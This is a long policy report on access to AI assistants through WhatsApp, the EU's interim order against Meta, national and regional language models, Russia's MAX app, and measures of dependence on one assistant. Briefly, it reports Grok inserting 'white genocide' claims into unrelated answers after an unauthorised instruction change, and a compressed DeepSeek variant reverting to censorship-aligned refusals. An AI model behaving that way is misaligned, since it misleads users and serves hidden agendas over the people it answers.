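Interim measures need less proof than a final decision, though the law firm Steptoe describes the threshold as fairly high. The Commission had to show that Meta had broken competition law "at first sight" and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has used the power only twice since gaining it in its current form in 2004. The other case was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*).

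The Commission alleges that Meta abused a dominant position, and it found that Meta, through WhatsApp, had dominated consumer messaging across the EEA since at least January 2023. People find it hard to leave a messaging app when all their contacts are on it, and new apps struggle to enter for the same reason. Because the finding concerns only messaging, the Commission did not have to show that Meta AI was the leading assistant anywhere, and it could act while Meta AI was still behind. A rule that applied only once one assistant dominated would take effect much later, when there might be little competition left to protect.

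The abuse was withdrawing access that Meta had already given. EU law seldom obliges a dominant company to share its facilities with competitors. If the company has always refused, a regulator must normally prove that access is indispensable to rivals. The legal test is easier to meet when a company has voluntarily opened its infrastructure and then shuts competitors out, as Steptoe explains. Meta had opened the WhatsApp Business API to other businesses, and until October 2025 its terms did not restrict general-purpose assistants. This distinction helped the Commission, but it may also encourage other platforms to refuse access from the start.

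Only serious and irreparable harm to competition counted, so wrong answers and missing languages did not. The Commission argued that small firms and newcomers can still challenge the large ones at this stage, and that a fine years later would not bring back the firms that had left. It could also rely on Broadcom, where it had established that harm can qualify even if it builds gradually.

Meta has some reason to hope it will win in court. In 2001, under an older version of its power to impose interim measures, the Commission imposed them on the data company IMS Health. Judges suspended the measures within months because they had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew the measures. Steptoe expects the final WhatsApp decision to depend on whether rivals need the API or merely find it attractive. That would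 bring back the harder test that the Commission could avoid in June.

The Commission could not easily have used its newer law for large platforms, the Digital Markets Act, because the Act has a fixed list of duties, and none requires WhatsApp to admit AI assistants. WhatsApp does fall under the Act, which requires it to connect with rival messaging services.

### Meta's defence

Meta has argued that general-purpose chatbots strain its systems and fall outside the purpose of the API, which it designed for businesses to talk to their customers. Brazil's tribunal did not think this justified excluding every outside assistant. The European Commission also rejected the technical argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta weakened that argument in March by offering to carry the same traffic for a fee. A fee could fairly cover the cost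 of extra servers, but Meta does not seem to have published an estimate of that cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fee it would account for.

Its second argument, that assistants do not depend on WhatsApp, is strong for ChatGPT, the largest rival. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, and ChatGPT was not on WhatsApp there for more than half of that time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI is also putting ChatGPT on other messaging apps, Kakao in South Korea and Viber elsewhere. The argument is weaker for Luzia, which cannot rely on people looking for it by name in the same way.

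The argument fails completely for someone who has only a WhatsApp bundle. The legal claim that rivals cannot do without WhatsApp is therefore probably easier to prove in Zimbabwe than in Germany, even though the order applies in Germany and not in Zimbabwe. This is an inference from how the bundles work, and COMESA's investigators would need figures on how many people have no other data.

Meta's third complaint, about price, was that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European companies that pay (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In June this was only partly right, because businesses paid for some kinds of message, such as marketing, but not yet for service messages. These are the ordinary replies a company sends after a customer writes to it, and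 they include an assistant's answers.

In September, however, Meta (2026) announced that it would charge businesses for service messages from 1 October. The order holds Meta to the terms of a year earlier, so a European bakery may now pay to tell a customer its opening hours, while OpenAI pays nothing to answer its users' questions. Charging both the same rate would remove that unfairness, but it might also exclude rival assistants again, because an assistant sends far more messages per person than a bakery and earns little or nothing from each.

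### Critics of the European and African cases

The Commission's case for urgency depends on the market being likely to tip towards a single provider, which ICLE doubts. A messaging app becomes more useful to each user as others join, but a person asking an assistant about crop disease gains little from a stranger using the same one. ICLE also argues that good training data is becoming less scarce, that new AI firms keep raising money, and that services are specialising instead of converging on one winner. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic casts doubt on the idea that large platforms can simply carry their dominance into AI. ICLE concludes that regulators can distort a young market by acting too early or let a monopoly become established by acting too late.

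This account covers competition between models well, but it covers less of how assistants reach users, which is where the Commission located the problem. Assistants may have weak network effects, but WhatsApp has very strong ones, and the ban let Meta use them to benefit its own assistant. Wrongly imposing an order is also easier to correct than wrongly withholding one. If the Commission loses, Meta can shut out its rivals again and will have lost some fees and server time, whereas if Meta loses after three years without an order, some of the firms that complained may no longer exist. However, a mistaken order may discourage other platforms from opening up, and nobody can count the services that never appear as a result.

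*Africa's Imitation Game in Competition Law* (Aralu, 2026) argues that African regulators copy Europe's most ambitious rules before they have the staff and courts to apply them. COMESA's commission, for instance, recently adopted rules for "gatekeepers" modelled on the Digital Markets Act. Aralu makes an exception for South Africa, whose authority relies on multi-year inquiries that employ economists when it acts on digital platforms. The article appeared on Truth on the Market, a blog that ICLE runs.

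Aralu's main evidence is a Lagos State High Court ruling that held Meta liable for a fake video on Facebook, with hardly any legal reasoning. Nigeria is not in COMESA and the case concerned privacy, so the ruling gives little idea of how COMESA's competition staff would handle WhatsApp. The WhatsApp case also needs less capacity than a whole gatekeeper regime, because an authority that wants the old terms back does not have to design anything. The published EU decision already sets out answers to Meta's technical arguments. Aziz Kitaka, who heads AdLegal, argued that African consumers should have the same protection as Europeans.

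COMESA would still have to establish WhatsApp's dominance in its own markets, and it would need a penalty large enough to make Meta comply. Brazil's fine is about US$50,000 a day. Meta's revenue is around US$200 billion a year, so the EU's maximum daily penalty would be about US$27 million, more than 500 times as much. Meta removed its charges in Europe but kept them in Brazil. The size of the penalties may not be the only reason, but winning a case does not open the gateway to rival assistants unless the authority can make Meta obey the ruling.

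### Access on the phone itself

Even where Meta complies, the order does not change Meta AI's position in the app. To use ChatGPT in WhatsApp, people must know that it exists, find its number and start a chat. Italy's original investigation is about this advantage for Meta AI. To win, the authority must show that users have no real option to use WhatsApp without the assistant and that the combination can exclude competitors. ICLE considers the law on such cases well developed but thinks the outcome is open because rivals may make up for the disadvantage with a better product or other ways to reach users.

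The same problem exists on phones. On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued binding measures on how Google must treat competing assistants on its Android operating system. It had found that Google's own AI services could use important phone functions that rivals could not, and it considered Gemini "uniquely placed" to become the leading assistant on mobile devices. According to Hausfeld, Google must give competitors equal access to those functions, in most cases by 1 August 2027. The Digital Markets Act did apply here, because one of its duties already covers access to an operating system's features.

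The Android measures go further than the WhatsApp order by requiring Google to build something new, whereas Meta had only to "go back to what they were doing", in Ribera's words. They bind Google only in the EU, although the same access could matter a great deal in poorer countries, where most phones run Android. Google could extend that access to the cheap phones it reaches in Africa and South Asia, but the measures don't require it to. Equal access to a phone's features also wouldn't help a customer whose data plan gives access to only one app.

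### What users gain from an open app

Competition law protects a rival's chance to reach users, but the June order sets no standard for what the rival tells them. An assistant that states the wrong dose of a medicine has the same right to return as one that states the correct dose. Supporters of open access can reply that competition will improve providers, but this works best when customers can judge quality. People quickly notice whether an assistant is slow or rude, but a parent who cannot afford to open another website has little way to tell that a confident answer about a fever was wrong. Competition may therefore improve speed and friendliness sooner than accuracy.

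The gain for language coverage could be larger, though it is indirect. Large companies have few commercial reasons to serve a language like Shona well. A university or a small firm might want to, and WhatsApp would be the obvious place to do it, since people already use it and nobody has to build or download an app. Meta's terms forbid general-purpose assistants from other providers, even where Meta AI handles the language badly. The fee would have much the same effect. At the lowest European rate, an assistant that sent ten replies a day to each of 10,000 people would owe Meta nearly €150,000 a month. Free access removes that barrier, but someone still has to pay to train and run the model. The firms that have complained so far include two serving Portuguese speakers in Brazil and several in the United States. None of the authorities has made neglected languages part of its case.

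The variety of views people encounter depends on which assistants they choose. If everyone settles on one of two American assistants, the answers may vary less than the number of assistants suggests. The Commission has said that its rules take no account of nationality, and Ribera noted that half of the complainants were American companies. An open gateway allows an assistant with a different outlook, built in the region, but does not ensure that anyone will build one.

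It is unknown whether users went back to the restored assistants. OpenAI's count of people who had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp was global and cumulative since the launch, so it is little help in estimating how many Europeans were using it when it left. OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*, the help page for the service, confirms the return to the EEA and warns that usage limits apply, but gives no user numbers. The return was also gradual. According to Notebookcheck, some people reported that WhatsApp suspended their accounts after they received a message from ChatGPT, and neither company had explained why.

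Six months is long enough for people to move to the ChatGPT app or get used to Meta AI. The Commission was worried about people who would stay with Meta AI because it was there. People who moved to the ChatGPT app have lost little, and their absence from WhatsApp would not be evidence that the order failed. Distinguishing the two groups would require weekly user counts for each assistant on WhatsApp, from before the ban and after rivals were allowed back, and a survey of what people did in between. The counts would also show whether Luzia, Poke and the other small firms came back. Meta has much of this information, and the Commission can ask for it while its investigation continues.

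## The case for a national or regional assistant

Opening WhatsApp to rivals would give a regional assistant a place to compete, but someone still has to build one. Many governments and language communities think a region should build, commission or at least choose its own assistant, because they see a danger in relying on one that a foreign company designs mainly for other languages and under other laws.

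Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, made this case at a technology conference in Bengaluru in November 2026. He said many Indians are proud that their country is the largest user of ChatGPT, but "we are exporting data and importing intelligence". He compared this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. He said Indians' questions help foreign companies improve their models, which then attract more Indian users (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

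A government could address part of this without building its own model, by forbidding providers to train on its citizens' chats. Poor language support and lack of local control are harder to fix by regulation. No authority can easily make a foreign company build a model that works well in Shona, and Zimbabwe's government had no say when Meta's new terms removed ChatGPT from WhatsApp.

### What a region can own

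The most ambitious option is to train a model from scratch, which lets the builder choose the training text, the tuning and the system prompt. Sarvam did this for the two models it released in 2026, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters. Sarvam still depends on foreign hardware. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the company has about 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips and wants 10,000, and that Nvidia is also one of its investors.

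A cheaper option is to adapt an open model, one whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. GoTo, the Indonesian company behind the ride-hailing app Gojek, took Google's Gemma 3 and continued its training on Indonesian text. GoTo controls the tuning and the system prompt, but Google chose nearly all of the earlier training data. Gemma 3's licence lets Google restrict uses that it believes break the licence terms, though Google would find it hard to switch off a copy on GoTo's machines.

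A region can also run a foreign open model unchanged on local computers, which keeps the conversations in the country. Signing a contract with a foreign provider is the quickest option and leaves the most under outside control. The contract can settle where the provider stores data and whether it trains on the chats, but the provider normally decides when to update the model and can leave when the contract ends.

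| Option | Who chose the training text | Who controls tuning and the system prompt | Can a foreign supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | The region | The region | Only by withholding chips |
| Adapt an open model | Mostly the foreign developer | The region | Not a copy already downloaded |
| Host a foreign open model unchanged | The foreign developer | The developer tunes it; the host writes the prompt | Not a copy already downloaded |
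| Contract with a foreign provider | The provider | The provider, within the contract | Yes |

### India's publicly backed company

In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it subsidised use of Nvidia chips. A month later, Sarvam published its first large release, which it had adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. In 2026 it released models it had trained from scratch. Its products cover 22 Indian languages. Sarvam has raised close to US$349 million since its founding in 2023, mostly from private investors.

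Sarvam handles more than two million conversations a day, according to Dhruvaraj. Even if a different person started each one, that would be about 60 million people a month. In May 2026, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India and Google's Gemini had 229 million. Indians spent 1.13 billion rupees (roughly US$12 million) in the ChatGPT app between April and June, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous financial year.

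The comparison is slightly unfair, because Sarvam mostly supplies other organisations. Its technology runs voice services in 10 languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system, and the insurer SBI Life is introducing its conversational agents for 80 million customers. People who phone Aadhaar may therefore use Sarvam without having chosen it, but they don't call Aadhaar for news or health advice. Sarvam's closest product to a general assistant is Indus, which Maharashtra is giving to 2,500 officials for drafting, translation and research, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work*. Few of the state's more than 100 million residents will ever use it.

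In the same week as Raghavan's speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that lets companies run AI models on computers in India. Six of its eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own, which caused an outcry. Bordoloi (2026) defends the company in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, arguing that Sarvam needs income while it works on better models, but concedes that public money is in effect subsidising chips that mostly run Chinese ones. Hosting the models in India answers Raghavan's complaint about exporting data but not about importing intelligence, since developers in China decided what those models learned.

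A policy of national independence can also produce its own dominant firm, as it has with Sarvam. Sarvam received US$345 million of the US$399 million that start-ups building AI for Indian languages raised in 2026, according to Das (2026) in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*. So far Sarvam dominates only in funding, since Indians can still choose among all the foreign assistants. But buyers have few Indian alternatives, as only two of the 257 models on the world market in August 2026 came from India, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026).

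### Southeast Asia's shared models

Singapore has tried to serve a whole region. Its national AI programme, AI Singapore, released the first SEA-LION models in 2023, the year the government announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for language models. SEA-LION covers 11 languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, a range that no single small country could easily afford to cover well. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has since promised to promote shared AI tools when the country chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

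AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, but from 2024 it built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. By July 2026 it had replaced Llama with Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026). AI Singapore could switch without anyone's permission, which is a real form of independence. But each switch also changed the training the model had received before AI Singapore added its own text, so the answers a Lao speaker gets may depend on decisions made in California one year and in Hangzhou the next.

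Developers mainly use SEA-LION to build other models and products, so it has no user count like ChatGPT's. GoTo and the mobile operator Indosat used it for their first Indonesian models in 2024. GoTo's latest model, released in October 2026, is built directly on Gemma 3 and supports Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak. It is free to use, including commercially. Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, reports that in the company's tests it had the highest combined score across the five languages among open models of similar size. It led in all four regional languages, but GoTo did not claim the same for Indonesian.

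A local builder has most to offer in the regional languages. GoTo worked with a university in Sumatra to collect modern Batak text, which a foreign company would have had little reason to do. But the four regional languages together supplied only about 10 billion of the 65 billion tokens, or pieces of words, in the new training text. A national assistant can still neglect the country's minorities, much as a foreign assistant neglects the country as a whole.

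### African-language models

African efforts have much less money. In September 2025, Nigeria's government and a local company, Awarri, released N-ATLaS, a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. It is adapted from a small Llama model, so most of its knowledge comes from Meta's model. Neither partner seems to have published usage figures. The coalition of mobile operators and language groups that GSMA announced in 2025 could matter more in the long run, because operators control the price of data and can promote an assistant to their customers.

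Control over distribution may matter more than the model. Even an excellent Shona assistant from a Zimbabwean university could not reach people whose data bundles cover only WhatsApp unless Econet zero-rated a separate app or COMESA required WhatsApp to allow other assistants. In places like this, a regional assistant depends on the same access rules as its foreign rivals.

### Contracts for a single foreign assistant

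Some governments have chosen a foreign assistant for their schools. In February 2025 Estonia announced an agreement with OpenAI to give ChatGPT to upper-secondary pupils, starting with about 20,000. In December 2025 El Salvador and xAI announced that xAI's assistant, Grok, would go into more than 5,000 public schools over two years and reach over a million pupils.

Such a contract gives a government bargaining power that individual users lack, so it can insist on privacy terms or on lessons that follow the national curriculum. Pupils also get a far stronger model than their country could build. But the provider keeps control of the system prompt. For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Nobody outside xAI could have prevented that, and a school system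 that used only Grok would have had no second assistant.

A school contract for one AI assistant narrows pupils' information more when they have few other sources. Nearly all Estonian teenagers have full internet access and can open another assistant at home. A Salvadoran pupil whose family has little data may not be able to, so the same kind of contract would probably create more dependence in El Salvador. This is an inference from the cost of access, since neither programme has published figures on what else its pupils use.

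### Russia's MAX and the state as gatekeeper

A government that owns the assistant can decide what the assistant leaves out. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, already require services to uphold "core socialist values". Russia has gone further in controlling the service people use to get information, and over about a year it moved most of the country onto a state-controlled messaging app.

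The state-controlled technology company VK modelled the app, MAX, on China's WeChat. Since 1 September 2025, every new phone sold in Russia has had to include it. The authorities ordered banks to stop contacting customers through WhatsApp and Telegram, pressed schools and universities to switch to MAX, and required property managers to use it to communicate with tenants, according to DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026). MAX is also on the official list of services that keep working when Moscow shuts down the internet (Dawn, 2026). During a shutdown, people in affected towns have access to only some online services, much like Zimbabweans with a WhatsApp bundle.

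Officials also wanted people to reach government services through MAX. The FSB, Russia's security service, initially blocked the app's connection to the state login system because it feared leaks of personal data, according to The Moscow Times' *Everything you need to know about Max, Russia's state-backed answer to WhatsApp* (2026). By February 2026 the app included a digital identity, electronic signatures and the government services portal (The Week, *Meet MAX, Russia's alternative after major WhatsApp block*, 2026). MAX gives the authorities sweeping powers to monitor messages and calls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Some officials reportedly bought a second phone to keep MAX off their main one.

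The state also blocked MAX's competitors. It banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022 and blocked WhatsApp and YouTube in February 2026, according to CPJ's *Russian independent journalists fear Max app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting* (2026). It blocked Telegram in April, after months of slowdowns. Nalivko, writing for the EU's project on Russian disinformation, says that MAX grew from about 2 million users in mid-2025 to more than 55 million that November. By June 2026 it reached 86.2 million people a month and had overtaken Telegram, according to figures from the research firm Mediascope in Проскура (2026), *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*.

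The user figures for MAX may be unreliable. Alexei Klontsak of Tatarstan's digital ministry said in September that 89 million Russians had registered, and nine days later Ведомости's *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 млн пользователей* (2026) put the daily audience above 90 million. An app cannot have more daily users than registered ones, so one of these figures must be wrong unless users abroad explain the gap. The research group OpenMinds also found inflated view counts on MAX channels. In Вечерняя Казань's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров*, Klontsak himself acknowledged that the audience was a result of the restrictions, but added that people would not use a wholly inconvenient service.

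Many Russians have kept their old apps, even though the state could make MAX almost unavoidable. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said that about 65 million people in Russia still opened it daily after the block, using tools that disguise their connection. In October WhatsApp's audience on Android phones grew for the first time since the blocks began, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026).

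When VK presented MAX in March 2025, the app's features included GigaChat, an AI assistant made by Sber, Russia's largest bank. Most reporting on MAX concerns messaging and surveillance, and there are no reliable figures on how many people use the assistant or for what. Russia is therefore strong evidence that a state can impose a gateway, but it is an inference that most people there would take their answers from a state assistant. That would need no new law, because the state already controls both MAX and Sber.

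A foreign company may also accept a government's demands so that it can stay in the country, but it can refuse, as Facebook reportedly did when Egypt wanted to monitor Free Basics users. A state-run assistant has no outside owner who could refuse, so its users depend on courts, journalists and competing services for protection. India still has all three, and Indians don't have to use Sarvam.

### Winning users

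Experience in India and Russia suggests that distribution matters more than national ownership in winning users. India's Sarvam has government backing, wide language coverage and patriotic appeal, yet ChatGPT has several times as many users. The Russian messaging app MAX gained its users through preinstallation, official pressure and the removal of rivals. The comparison is imperfect because people join a messaging app to reach their contacts and have no such reason to join an assistant. If it holds, though, a national assistant will probably remain a minority choice in a democracy that leaves its market open, at least among people whose language foreign models handle well.

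A national or regional assistant can be useful even if only a minority of people choose it. According to Raghavan, almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and many of them would rather talk than type. An assistant that served a million Batak or Shona speakers well would be a success, even if its usage share were too small to satisfy investors. It would also give journalists and doctors local answers to compare with those from foreign assistants.

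### Faults that come with the base model

Google trained the Gemma 3 model that GoTo used on about 14 trillion tokens. GoTo added 65 billion, an increase of less than half of one per cent. Text used late in training has a disproportionate effect, which is why the model's Javanese can improve so much. But its knowledge of medicines or foreign history, and any mistakes in that knowledge, probably still come almost entirely from the text Google selected.

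Builders can remove a fault from a model if they know what to look for. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that it had avoided because of Chinese censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a version of the retrained model mostly answered freely, but that a compressed copy went back to refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper machines, which a poor country is likely to need. GoTo offers a compressed version of its model for a single consumer graphics card and says that this version is less accurate. A region that adapts a foreign model should therefore test the exact copy that its people will use.

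### What upkeep costs a small country

Adapting a model has become cheap. GoTo trained its model for five days on 64 Nvidia H200 chips, then spent three days refining the result with instructions it had written with local universities. If all eight days used the same 64 chips, the final runs took about 12,300 chip-hours and cost less than US$40,000 at an assumed rental price of US$3 per chip-hour. This excludes failed experiments, salaries and text collection, which probably cost far more.

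Answering questions costs money every day. Suppose a million people each ask ten questions a day and receive 300-word answers. Models split text in low-resource languages into more tokens than English text, so each answer might take 800 tokens, or 8 billion a day for all users. At an assumed US$0.30 per million tokens, the bill would be about US$880,000 a year. Voice would add to that, but most governments could afford even several times as much.

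Maintaining a national assistant is harder than launching one. The best open models improve every few months, so an adapted model soon falls behind unless someone repeats the adaptation on a newer base model, as AI Singapore has done several times. Maintenance requires a permanent team of engineers, speakers of the language who can judge the answers, and people who correct errors when a vaccine schedule or an election date changes. If the funding ends after the launch, the country is left with an official assistant that confidently gives outdated answers.

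Very small countries have another way to get better answers in their own language. In 2023 Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, supplied volunteers to correct and rate GPT-4's answers so that OpenAI could improve its Icelandic. Icelanders get the improvements through an assistant they already use, and OpenAI pays to run it, but Iceland does not control the system prompt, the price or the next model. Neighbouring countries could instead share the cost of a model they control. Zimbabwe and Mozambique, for example, both have Shona speakers, and a joint assistant would also be harder for either government to turn into its own mouthpiece.

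## How far any region depends on one assistant

The arguments for free access, open gateways and national assistants all matter more if one assistant can become most people's main source of information. Sceptics doubt that it can, because people also listen to the radio, ask relatives and read newspapers, and anyone who dislikes an assistant's answers can usually try another for free.

The most widely quoted figures seem to show that some countries do depend heavily on one assistant. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that the Chinese assistant DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China in late 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Republic World (2026) reports further Microsoft estimates of around 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, and 11% to 14% in several African countries, including Ethiopia, Uganda, Niger and Zimbabwe. Microsoft's May 2026 edition gives no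 shares for individual assistants, so these seem to be its latest estimates.

The percentages cover only people who use assistants, and in most of these countries few people do. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues), the technical paper behind Microsoft's estimates, calculates how many working-age people used any AI service in the first half of 2025. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of how many people use DeepSeek.

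| Country | DeepSeek's share, late 2025 | Working-age people using any AI service, early 2025 | Working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Russia | 43% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Iran | 25% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Syria | 23% | 6.7% | 1.5% |

The last column is a little low, because it combines figures from different halves of the year and AI use was growing. AI use in China had reached about 20% by mid-2025, which would put DeepSeek at about 18% of working-age people. In Belarus, Russia and Iran, use grew by 25% to 31% from early 2025 to early 2026, according to Microsoft. That is not enough to change the overall pattern. DeepSeek had most of the market in Belarus, but only about one working-age person in twenty used it.

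### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft uses telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out, to estimate what fraction of users visited any of 19 listed AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. It excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. Where unusually few people share their data, it mixes the local figure with the world average, weighting the two equally if a country's data-sharing rate is half the usual level.

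Microsoft then adjusts for how many working-age people have a computer or tablet. To add phones, it assumes that each country's ratio of mobile to desktop AI use matches its ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which it takes from the analytics firm StatCounter.

Suppose 20% of a country's Windows users visit AI services and the adjustment for computer ownership is 0.3. Multiplying these gives a desktop estimate of 6%. If phones generate twice as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that 12% of people use AI on a phone. It then subtracts 0.7 points for people who do both (6% of 12%), for a total of 17.3%. About two thirds of that total comes from the phone estimate, though Microsoft's data came from computers.

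This method estimates how many people use AI at all. Microsoft does not seem to have published a separate method for estimating DeepSeek's share, which is presumably based on data from the same Windows users. If so, the estimate assumes that people use the same assistants on their phones as on their computers.

### What the count leaves out

That assumption is weakest where people depend most on phones. Microsoft's list includes Meta AI's website but not WhatsApp. People in Sub-Saharan Africa reach Meta AI almost entirely through WhatsApp, so the count would miss nearly all of its use there. The estimate for Zimbabwe therefore mostly describes people with access to a computer. Zimbabweans on WhatsApp bundles cannot open DeepSeek, and counting them would lower DeepSeek's share and raise Meta AI's, perhaps by a lot.

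Data from India give a rough check on Microsoft's estimates of AI use. Misra and colleagues estimated that 14.2% of working-age Indians used AI in the first half of 2025. India was not among the 15 countries where use had grown fastest by early 2026, and the slowest of those grew by 24.6%, so India's figure was then at most about 17.7%, or roughly 175 million people. But ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India that May, nearly twice as many. Some of them were outside working age, and app companies may count one person on two devices twice, but the gap still suggests that Microsoft's method misses a large part of AI use in a country where most people go online by phone.

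For China, Microsoft's list leaves out Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The research firm QuestMobile ranked Doubao above DeepSeek in monthly users by the autumn of 2025. Unless Microsoft has since added Doubao, DeepSeek's 89% share excludes its largest competitor.

Misra and colleagues warn that their data is limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. They also had too little data for Ethiopia and Uganda, so they combined the two countries with six neighbours into a single East African estimate. If Microsoft calculated DeepSeek's shares in the same way, the figures for Ethiopia and Uganda are not independent of each other.

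Microsoft also has a commercial interest. It sells Copilot, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and bans its own employees from using DeepSeek, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft's report describes open models like DeepSeek's as a possible means of extending Chinese influence. There is no evidence that this affected the numbers, but outsiders cannot check them because the telemetry is private.

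### Usage share and attention share

A perfect count of users would give an assistant's usage share, but not its attention share, which is the share of what people learn about the world that comes from it. Suppose 80% of a country's assistant users choose the same assistant, and assistants supply 10% of what the average person learns about the world. If people rely on that assistant about as much as others rely on its rivals, its attention share is 80% of 10%, or 8%. The other 92% comes from television, radio, friends, search engines and other assistants.

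An assistant with an 8% attention share would be in the range of a large broadcaster, but far from controlling what a country knows. Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes* reports that the economists Andrea Prat and Patrick Kennedy studied 36 countries and found at least one media organisation with a share of 8% or more in each. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky, which would have given Murdoch's companies about 10% of attention to news in Britain. Britain's competition authority recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News.

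An average can hide people who depend on a single source. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay by Prat, describes an imaginary country of 20 million people with two television channels, each watched by 10 million. The first channel's viewers get no other news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three sources besides the channel. The channels have equal audiences, but the first has 50% of the country's attention and the second has 18.75%.

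For a woman whose data plan reaches only the assistant in the first example, that assistant's share of assistant use is 100%. If radio, neighbours and messages from friends supply half of what she learns, its attention share for her is 50%, about six times the national average. If a quarter of the population were in her position and everyone else stayed at 8%, the national average would rise to 18.5%.

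She could depend on the assistant even more for a particular subject. She may learn from the radio who won an election, but not how much medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. If the clinic is far away, the assistant may be the only source she can ask. Attention share averages over everything a person learns, so it understates this kind of dependence.

The people most exposed are probably poor. Prat and Kennedy analyzed a 2017 online survey of more than 72,000 people, carried out for the Reuters Institute, and found that low earners, people who had not gone to college, women and older people used fewer news sources. The survey did not record how long people spent with each source, so Prat and Kennedy had to assume that each person split their attention equally among their sources.

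### How much power an attention share could give

*Media Power* (Prat, 2015) turns attention share into a measure of how far a media owner could swing an election. In its model, candidates A and B compete, and σ, a number from 0 to 1, describes B's quality relative to A's. Voters would prefer B if they knew σ was above one half. They learn about the candidates from news items, and an honest source reports an item in B's favour with probability σ.

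An owner who wants A to win controls a fraction *a* of the public's attention and reports only items that favour A. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one item. That item favours B only if it comes from an honest source, which has probability 1 − *a*, and if the honest source's item happens to favour B, which has probability σ. B therefore gets a vote share of (1 − *a*)σ. A wins as long as this is below one half, which means as long as σ is below 1/(2(1 − *a*)). Prat rescales that threshold so that 0 means no influence and 1 means complete control:

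power = *a* / (1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 1.

An owner with an attention share of 8% has an index of 0.087 and could reverse an election that the better candidate would otherwise have won by up to 8.7 percentage points. At 18.5%, the limit is about 23 points, close to the 22 points that Prat calculated from American survey data for News Corp, then the owner of Fox News. At 50% or more, the owner can decide any election.

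These are upper limits because Prat assumes that voters trust every source completely and never drop a biased one, and that the owner doesn't care about profit or reputation. The result also depends heavily on how much voters remember. If they remember a very large number of items, a source that reaches fewer than half of voters has no power, because the typical voter never sees it.

Prat also calculated a more realistic limit, using an existing estimate of how much Fox News changed American votes. This version treats 91% of voters as immune to manipulation, which cuts the limit from 8.7 points to 0.7 for an 8% attention share, and to about 1.7 points for an 18.5% share. The calculation doesn't show whether people are more or less resistant to an assistant than to a television channel.

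The index can probably cover assistants, although it was not designed for them. Prat counted news aggregators such as Google News as sources because whoever controls the algorithm can favour some stories over others. An assistant's provider has at least as much control, since it also shapes the wording. The index would still miss many of the relevant harms, because it measures only deliberate attempts to win elections. An assistant that gives the wrong dose for a medicine can hurt people even if its provider is politically neutral and wants to get the answer right.

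### How many people get news from assistants

For news, the 10% in the example above is probably too high. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 10% of respondents worldwide used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. Even if everyone in that 1% used the same assistant, almost everyone else would still rely mainly on other sources.

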